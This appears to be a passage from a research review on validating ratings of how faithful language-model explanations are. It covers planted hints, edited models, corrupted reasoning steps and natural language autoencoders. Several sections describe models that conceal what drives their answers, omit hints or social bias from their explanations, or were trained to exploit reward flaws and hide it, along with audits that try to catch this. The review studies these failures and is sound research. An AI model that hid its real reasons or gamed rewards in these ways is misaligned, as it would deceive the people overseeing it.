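Under all of the frameworks, close agreement between raters does not make the 4.6 valid. The frameworks differ on a less extreme hypothetical case, in which a company's models skip steps when they use a hidden clue and don't mention it. Raters notice the gaps, and their ratings correlate at 0.8 with faithfulness. The company then releases a new model that fills in the missing steps, and the correlation for that model is zero.

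On the causal account, the ratings were valid for the old models, because hiding the clue caused the gaps, but they are not valid for the new one. Cronbach and Meehl would treat the new result as a reason to revise either the network or the interpretation of the ratings. Researchers could limit their claim to models that leave gaps, or decide that the ratings had measured completeness all along.

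Even for the old models, the faithfulness ratings could look less valid under Campbell and Fiske's method. If plausibility ratings also correlated at 0.8 with faithfulness, there would be no evidence that raters could tell the two properties apart. The faithfulness ratings might still be useful for finding hidden clues.

For Messick and Kane, the answer depends on how the ratings are used. The company might be justified in using them to choose which of the old models' explanations to investigate, but not to compare the old models with the new one. It would also need to consider what happens if it trains models to get high ratings, since a model could learn to fill in the steps and still use the clue.

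Before anyone has examined the models, ratings might already be valid on the causal account, because causes operate whether or not anyone has checked. Messick, however, treats validity as a judgement about evidence, so without evidence the claim that the ratings are valid has no support. Researchers who call their ratings valid may therefore mean either that the ratings respond to faithfulness or that they have good grounds for thinking so, and only the second meaning helps a reader decide whether to trust the ratings.

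In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the accounts of validity as applied to claims that language models can reason or understand other minds. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, arguing that the causal account would require proof that something like reasoning exists inside a model, and that Messick's and Kane's accounts give little help in defining reasoning.

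The first objection has less force for faithfulness. Freiesleben accepts that researchers have identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and many explanations make similarly narrow claims. Researchers can also edit a model and observe the result, which psychologists can rarely do with a personality trait. The causal account is therefore more practical here than in most of psychology, although researchers still need a network to define what counts as faithful. Freiesleben also cites proposals to treat the three approaches as complementary.

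### Validity theory in AI evaluation

Many AI evaluations do not even report reliability properly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not be typical. The paper recommends statistics suited to each design, but warns that agreement between raters who see distorted material shows only that they agree about the distortion. For faithfulness ratings, a better statistic would only measure more accurately how much people agree about a text.

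A single measure of validity can also hide which errors raters miss. In the study by Chen and colleagues, judges rarely changed their verdicts when an edit altered the construct. All seven judges were better at noticing edits that made a scientific claim broader than edits that made it more certain, by an average of about 12 percentage points. Raters of explanations might similarly notice when an explanation cites an irrelevant fact but miss when it presents a minor influence as the decisive one. A validity study should therefore include several kinds of unfaithfulness and report results for each separately.

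Peh and colleagues address a different weakness, which affects tests of how well people work with AI. A candidate can paste the question into the AI and submit its reply, so the test may measure the AI instead of the candidate. They recommend finding out in advance how often this succeeds, and call that rate the item's AI floor. If the floor is c and a candidate's chance of success is P, the item gives only 1 − c/P of the information about the candidate that it would give without a floor, or a quarter when c is 0.6 and P is 0.8.

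Faithfulness ratings have a floor, which is the score an explanation can get when its writer knows nothing about the model. Schuff and colleagues' artificial system scored 6.1 out of 7 without any underlying model, so a 6.1 for a real system on the same form would not be evidence that its explanations described its model. Researchers can estimate the floor with little effort by having someone write explanations from the questions and answers alone.

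*Position*, a 2026 paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, argues for tests designed specifically for AI and against giving language models human personality and intelligence tests. It argues that a study supports a claim about measurement only if the results could easily have contradicted that claim. By that standard, if a panel would rate the carrying explanation 4.6 whatever the model did, the rating doesn't support the claim that the panel is measuring faithfulness.

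The paper also asks for checks of measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same relation to the construct in every group. In symbols,

P(R | F, g) = P(R | F),

where R is the rating, F the true faithfulness and g the group. For explanations, g could be the format. If written explanations average 4.5 and highlights 3.0 when both are equally faithful, the ratings can't show which format is more faithful, even if they rank explanations correctly within each one. Checking this requires written explanations and highlights that researchers already know to be equally faithful.

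## Models with a known mechanism as a standard for checking ratings

A second panel of readers cannot establish which written explanations and highlights are equally faithful, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. A detector trained on a panel's labels may also reproduce that panel's mistakes.

A standard for checking ratings has to come from outside the text of the explanation. Researchers can create one by changing the model, its input or its reasoning, so that they know at least one fact about the mechanism before anyone reads the explanation.

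### Edited models that answer "No" for different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) take a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and make two versions of a language model, one that treats Berlin as the capital and one that treats London as the capital. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons, so an explanation that is correct for one version is wrong for the other.

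They use these pairs to test automatic metrics of faithfulness. A good metric should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

D = (1/N) Σ 1[F(matching explanation) > F(other explanation)].

N is the number of pairs, F is the metric's score for an explanation of the model under test, and 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that picked at random would score 0.5.

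The benchmark, released in February 2025 and revised that December, has four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Paris. In object counting, a model might count how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, even for a model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. Multi-hop reasoning changes one fact in a question that takes several steps to answer. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version can answer France because Paris is its capital, while the other, edited to give France a different capital, has to rely on Paris being a French city.

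Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives each metric's lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of task and model.

| Metric | What a faithful explanation should do | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | Mention a word inserted into the question, if the word changes the answer | 0.00 every time |
| Simulatability | Help another model predict the answer | 0.01 to 0.08 |
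| Early Answering | Lead to a different answer when cut short | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Filler Tokens | Lead to a different answer when dots replace it | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Adding Mistakes | Lead to a different answer when it contains an error | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | Lead to the same answer when reworded | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | Depend on the same input words as the answer | 0.35 to 0.90 |
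| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Depend on the same input words as the answer | 0.32 to 0.94 |

All seven metrics often failed to beat chance. Paraphrasing did best, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of its eight results. On multi-hop reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance, but that task has only 200 questions, so a small advantage would be hard to detect.

The scores near zero overstate how badly the metrics did, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and a yes-or-no metric will often give both explanations the same score. On fact-checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.008, while the version that measures changes in probability scored 0.824. Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits probably failed mostly by producing ties rather than by scoring the wrong explanation higher.

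A low score can also mean that the edit did not work. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower for text that a model assigns higher probability. An edited model should give the matching explanation lower perplexity than the other one. This happened almost always on fact-checking but less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because the edits there contradicted well-known facts. If an edit fails, the "matching" explanation may not match the model, and a metric that correctly tracks the model will score lower. The highest and lowest scores for CC-SHAP both come from the analogy task, so neither is good evidence about the metric.

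In the main experiments, the researchers stated the new fact in the prompt, left the models' weights unchanged, and treated the model and prompt together as the edited model. They also tried MEMIT, which rewrites the weights, and report that Qwen's scores under the two methods were strongly correlated across metrics, at 0.91 for fact-checking. That correlation depends on Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, which scored close to zero under both methods. Among the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.4, so the metrics that scored best with the prompt were not the ones that scored best with MEMIT.

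Editing a model gives clearer examples of false explanations than of true ones. If a model has been edited to treat Berlin as the capital, the explanation "Because London is the capital" is false on almost any account. "Because Berlin is the capital" is true only if the model used the new fact, and it might have answered "No" for some other reason. Most of the explanations in the benchmark are also scripted. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks, they often didn't mention the edits.

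The same formula works for people if F is a panel's average rating and each explanation appears with both models. Raters who judge only the text then score at chance. The analogy task does not allow a full swap, because Paris is a French city in both versions. A rater who always preferred the sentence about cities would score 100% on this task, and one who always preferred the sentence about capitals would score zero, even if neither knew anything about the model.

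### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also add a known cause to the question instead of modifying the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." When the model switches to B, they count its explanation as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it does not.

Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge such hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

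The acknowledgement rate also depends on which text researchers search. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of the cases. Raters who see only the final answer are therefore judging a different explanation from raters who see the thinking text, and one can meet the criterion when the other does not.

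Even deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. On flattering hints, two of Young's classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.06. In their paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava had a language model decide whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged actually mentioned it. Most chains never mentioned the hint, so a judge could reach high agreement by usually answering no. The researchers repeated two of their analyses on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

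A changed answer is good evidence that the hint affected it, especially if the model's answers are stable without a hint. It does not show how the model used the hint or whether the rest of the explanation is true. Suppose a chain of thought mentions the hint and then gives five steps of chemistry that had no effect on the answer. It would pass the hint test. A rater who gave it a low score because of the chemistry would be right, but the rating would count as a mistake under this test.

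The hint test may also fail explanations that are incomplete but otherwise accurate. With three small models, Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of chains of thought failed it. But when they replaced those chains with dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The model was evidently using text that had been labelled unfaithful under the hint test.

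They also sampled many chains for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the chance of this was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B in 16 attempts. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that single chains leave things out for lack of space. But more attempts can never lower the chance of at least one mention, and a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts. The contrast between hints is better evidence, since extra attempts made little difference when the small models got their hint from metadata or from black squares marking an option. A rater also usually sees only one chain, and a mention in another chain does not make that one more complete.

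Their strongest argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the chain of thought. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain).

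The hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint, and the analysis uses chains that never mention the hint. Suppose the probability of B is 0.05 with the original question and chain, 0.30 after adding only the hint, and 0.45 after substituting only the hinted chain. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets.

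So a chain can carry part of a hint's influence on the answer without mentioning the hint, but this does not make the chain faithful. The professor's hint might lead a model to choose B and then write a one-sided case for it. Feeding that case back to the model would raise the probability of B, even if none of the arguments had led the model to choose B.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of an answer in the model's chain of thought. They asked three models for lists that almost always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking text telling it to leave Einstein out, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a milder one (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was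 missing.

| Model | Expected item still listed, extreme / mild | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme / mild |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The models often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting a more diverse range of fields. These explanations would be useful for testing raters, because they sound reasonable but omit a cause the researcher knows about. The disclosure rates may be too low, however, because the 30,000 follow-up answers match the total number of altered responses and so seem to include lists that still had the expected item. If answers about those lists never counted as disclosures, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 with mild reasons would be 0.35 / 0.56, or about 63%, among lists that left the item out. The low rates for extreme reasons would hardly change.

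### Corrupted steps and the final answer line

Hints test whether an explanation leaves out a cause. Researchers often test whether the written steps matter by corrupting some of them and checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this test can reveal where the answer is written rather than where the model computes it.

The school maths problems in GSM8K come with worked solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia gave the problems and solutions to Qwen 2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, which would normally suggest that the important reasoning happens there. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the other steps alone, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

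A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the answer line was correct, accuracy hardly depended on whether the reasoning was sound. But when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% for the smaller model and from 5% to 35% for the larger one.

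Sensitivity to the end of a chain is not universal either. Garcia also wrote problems whose solutions gave the key quantities early and did not restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B copied it every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Corruption tests can still mislead when used on larger models. With the answer line removed, Qwen 2.5-32B got at least 98% of problems right whichever third of the solution Garcia corrupted, but only 30% right from the question alone. The solution helped, although the model did not need any single third of it.

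Garcia recommends three controls for such tests: measuring how often the model can answer from the question alone, noting where the text states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain before deciding which part matters. The replacement text also needs checking, since Phi-3-mini put the wrong sign on 58 of 100 answers when one filler sentence replaced the answer line. The main experiments used GSM8K's own solutions instead of chains the models had written, so they show how a model reads a solution and only indirectly how it produces one.

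Some newer tests deal with redundancy by corrupting the surrounding steps as well. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask for the answer at that point, and measure the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

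TTS = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.89 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. A test that kept the earlier steps intact would have found a drop of only 0.01.

On a collection of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps largely preserved its accuracy, which supports the measure. But later steps scored higher on average and are also more likely to state the answer, so a high score near the end of a chain could reflect Garcia's confound. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with stated answers removed.

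### Models trained to hide something

An ideal criterion would be a model whose whole procedure the researcher had written, like a program that adds by carrying digits. In most current tests with language models, researchers control only one thing the model has learned or one piece of information it has.

Several of these tests evaluate natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models. The verbaliser takes an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

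error = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are useful by giving them to automated auditors investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The auditors found the root cause more often with the descriptions than with other tools. This test is demanding because the researchers knew the right answer in advance and the auditors could fail to find it. But researchers can know what a model learned in training without knowing which computation produced a particular output.

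Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed more of these audits. They test whether descriptions reveal knowledge that a model is withholding, show that a hint misled it, or show that it is making something up. Scores on every evaluation improved early in training, but longer training could lower scores on some of the audits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which further training improved reconstruction while the descriptions' success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

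Small artificial models allow more exact checks. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained models on stories and market scenes made from templates, so the true content was known without human judgement. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser wrote something false and the reconstructor had learned to recover the activation from the false wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

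Dingeto then trained the artificial models so that a simple classifier could read chosen facts from the models' activity. New verbalisers described those facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the facts became easy for a classifier to read, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

Dingeto's truth labels cover what an activation contains, and the paper explicitly excludes what the model then does with those contents from its use of "faithfulness". A description could correctly report that an activation contains the number 36 but wrongly claim that the model is about to carry a digit. Checking ratings against these labels would therefore show whether people can recognise true statements about a model's contents, which is only part of recognising a faithful explanation.

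### Why the check must be able to refute the explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an October 2026 critique by Šekrst and Geld, argues that a good reconstruction does not show that a description is faithful. For example, a description might combine the claim that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could then leave the score almost unchanged.

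Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require faithful descriptions. They also removed individual claims about the input, one at a time, to test how each affected the reconstruction. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score contains some information about truth. But removing false claims did more harm when they were related to the input, and false claims did not become rarer during training. According to the critique, this is evidence that descriptions score well for being close to the topic, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. The test covered claims about the input, so it provides no direct evidence on claims about what the model was doing.

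Dingeto found the same weakness in a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. Reconstructions from its descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a specific claim with a false one made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats 2% as a minimum, since the test can miss claims that matter. Much of the missing detail was also hard to recover from the activation by other means, so the verbaliser may have been filling gaps with guesses.

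Because of such problems, the critique's independence requirement is that the check on an explanation must be able to refute it and must be one that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. Researchers would derive predictions from the description, change the state it refers to, and see whether the model behaves as predicted. For example, if the model really is deciding to soften bad news, suppressing that state should make its bad news blunter. Researchers would score a description by how many such predictions came true.

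The experiment has to test the right claim, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", and converted the difference into a change in the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This is evidence that the activity influenced the rhyme, although the researchers count the method as successful only about half the time. In another experiment, they changed what a description presented as rewarded, and the model's choices changed too. According to the critique, this result fits a state that represents the model's belief about rewards, but it also fits one that represents the task instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Since all three accounts predict the result, the experiment cannot refute any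 of them.

Ratings also need an independent check for each claim they are supposed to cover. For example, a planted hint can refute an explanation that denies using the hint, but it cannot refute a false account of the chemistry in the rest of the explanation.

Checking ratings against a known mechanism is hardest for models in ordinary use, where people most want to do it. Researchers can know about a hidden objective that they trained into a model, but they have no such record of the mechanisms in these models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face this problem when they use descriptions to detect whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. They can make a conversation look more or less like a test and see whether the descriptions change, but they cannot observe the suspicion itself.

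### Choosing a criterion

| Criterion | What researchers fix | What they assume | Resemblance to natural cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Which of two facts the model accepts | The edit worked and the answer depends on it | Real models, but strange facts and mostly scripted explanations |
| Planted hint | A cause that changed the answer | The change was not due to chance, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint | Close to cases where a user's opinion sways a model, but not to cases without an outside cue |
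| Inserted thought | A reason in the model's own thinking text | The model treats the inserted text as its own | Real follow-up explanations of an artificial cause |
| Corrupted step | The reasoning that the model reads | The effect comes from the reasoning and not from a stated answer | Ordinary problems, but errors that the model might never make |
| Trained behaviour | A habit or objective learned in training | The model acted on it in the case being rated | Close if the behaviour is subtle, less so if it is blatant |
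| Artificial data | The information in the training text | The activation holds that information and the model uses it | Low, since the models are small and the texts formulaic |

The right test depends on what an explanation claims. Editing a fact suits explanations that cite that fact, while planting a hint can test whether an explanation omits an influence. Corrupting a step can test whether the answer depended on that part of the reasoning. None of these tests would establish whether a model carried a 1 in an addition problem, which requires an intervention inside the model.

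Planted hints are probably the most practical starting point for chains of thought. Researchers can produce them in large numbers and measure a hint's effect by repeating runs with and without it, and the model writes its own explanation. Edited models are better for showing raters an explanation that is certainly false, once a separate check has confirmed the edit. But raters who do well with planted hints or edited models may not do well on explanations produced without either. Probes trained on constructed unfaithful chains mostly failed to generalize to chains labelled by experts, and people may have the same difficulty.

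## Rating tasks whose answers depend on the mechanism

Researchers can use a planted hint to show that ratings are wrong, but the hint gives raters who see only the text no additional evidence. Researchers can also change the task by asking people only what an explanation claims and testing that claim with an experiment, by having people predict what the model will do on a changed question, or by showing them evidence about the model before they rate.

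### Reading a claim and testing it

Suppose a model says it chose a diagnosis because of the patient's blood pressure. Raters can tell from reading the explanation that it makes this claim, but not whether the blood pressure affected the answer. To find out, researchers can change the blood pressure in the question and ask again.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, built a measure of faithfulness on this division of labour. They split the information in a question into concepts, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and give each concept two scores. The causal effect (CE) is how far the model's answers shift when that concept changes and everything else stays the same:

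CE = average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers to the original question).

The average covers the alternative values of the concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time before a change, and each half the time after it, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

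The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations which imply that the concept influenced its answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question:

faithfulness = corr(CE, EE).

One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or that it cannot tell.

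| Concept | GPT-3.5, CE | GPT-3.5, EE | GPT-4o, CE | GPT-4o, EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected them most. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and its explanations attributed this to the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The correlation between how much each concept affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report a score of −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Their score differs from the simple correlation because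 they pool information across questions to stabilize estimates based on so few concepts.

GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, although it also almost never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. A model can therefore score well despite a serious omission, so the scores for individual concepts are more informative than a single correlation. Across 30 such questions, both GPT models tended to cite people's behaviour and leave out their social identity, regardless of how much effect each had. The correlation also means little when no concept has much effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three effects in the bake sale question round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 depends on tiny differences.

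In this study, GPT-4o judged whether each explanation implied that a concept had influenced the answer or merely mentioned it. The researchers checked its judgments of 20 explanations, all from an example about two applicants for a nursing job, and found no mistakes. GPT-4o also wrote the altered questions, and the researchers found errors in 3 of the 50 social bias questions they checked and 5 of the 50 medical ones.

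People could do this reading instead. Their agreement would mean more than agreement about faithfulness, because they could settle disputes by pointing to the text. But they would need a precise question, because mentioning a hint is not the same as giving it as a reason. In *Lie to Me*, one of Young's classifiers counted 97.3% of chains of thought as faithful on flattering hints, while a stricter one counted 53.9%. On a different type of hint, the figures were 80.6% and 77.7%. Young compared the classifiers only with each other, not with human labels, so the results don't show which one read the chains correctly.

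A form for human readers could have separate options for explanations that cite wealth as a reason, those that deny it played a part, and those that never mention it. Matton and colleagues count a factor as denied if the explanation doesn't mention it. That seems fair when the factor has a large effect, but harsh when the effect is small and the explanation is short.

The experiment can also produce the wrong result for a claim that readers have understood perfectly. One medical question describes a young woman with anorexia, and all three models always cited her eating disorder. Removing the statement that she was anorexic barely changed their answers (effects of 0.04 or less), but the question still described her refusing meals and insisting that she was fat, so the models could probably infer the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest changing related concepts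 together. Their evidence against Claude's explanations of the same question is stronger. Those explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never cited the fact that she was alert and oriented, which had an effect of 0.32.

### Removing the reasons that a clinical model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six language models answered each question and listed the clinical concepts behind their answer, so nobody had to extract the reasons from prose. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. A model's score is

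score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts.

On average, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The score was 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

That conclusion needs a correction for unstable answers, because some answers would have changed even if the researchers had removed nothing. When they asked the models each unaltered question ten times, the average share of runs that gave the same answer ranged from 73% for OpenBioLLM to 96% for MedGemma. The score is not adjusted for this variation. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini reword the questions while keeping every clinical detail. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did.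 OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, changed its answer after 51% of rewordings and 28% of removals. Unstable answers could account for much of its score, and models are likely to be less stable on questions they get wrong.

The score can also be too low. If several symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used them all. This is more likely on easy questions, which models usually get right, so it could also help explain why correct answers scored lower. The test also counts only whether the answer changed, so it misses a removal that cuts the model's confidence from 95% to 60%.

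It is not always clear what the researchers removed. In their worked example, GPT-4o mini has to predict a test result for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model inferred two of the three concepts that count as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, and the printed case summary mentions neither.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap is weak evidence that the models had different reasons, because a single model's lists of concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 14% from one run to the next. Some of the mismatch may come from different wording for the same concept, which human readers would be good at recognising.

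The clinical test covers only the reasons a model cites, so a model could get a perfect score by naming one real reason and omitting a more important one. Matton and colleagues' measure can detect the omission because it tests every concept in the question. If they work, both tests measure whether the influences a model reports are the ones that change its answers. They don't measure how the model computes an answer from those influences. An explanation of 36 + 59 that cites both numbers would pass whether the model carried digits or estimated the total.

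### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Prediction tasks ask people to use an explanation instead of judging it. The rater sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. Researchers compare raters who have the explanation with raters who do not:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Many small changes leave the answer as it was, so a rater who always predicts the same answer again may already do well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore also divides the gain by the room for improvement:

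normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%.

The paper tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on tasks such as deciding whether a patient had heart disease. The changed questions usually differed from the originals in one or two details. The raters here were five language models. Averaged over all five, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

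Prediction can expose explanations that sound reasonable but do not fit what the model does. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Among ten models for which the paper gives figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

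But much of the benefit does not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Replacing each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer reduced the normalised gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The paper takes this difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The rest of the gain could come from general information about the task, or from the models deciding in similar ways, so that an accurate explanation of one is partly true of another. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities.

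*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. The models' chains of thought raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after answering raised it by 3 to 4 points. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and by 18 points on average when it was predicting the other two models. Chains sometimes came close to giving the answer away. In one example, the chain already included the fact that the passage never mentioned the office in the second question.

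Fluency made little difference in that study. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini turned the selected evidence into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Good writing may therefore raise scores less on a prediction task than on a rating scale.

The evidence that explanations help people is much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, over 700 questions in each phase, so the improvement could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from considering the question a second time, since the volunteers seem to have made a first prediction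 before they saw the explanation.

Judging by their written comments, people predicted the model's answer to the changed question well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to that question. Others appear to have dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the answer.

Language models gained far more than people did on the same kind of task, an average of 15 or 16 points for a strong judge and 30 or 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess, because the judges could decline to predict. On the questions that people had answered, a language-model judge agreed with the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Studies that use models as predictors are therefore poor evidence that people would benefit from the same explanations.

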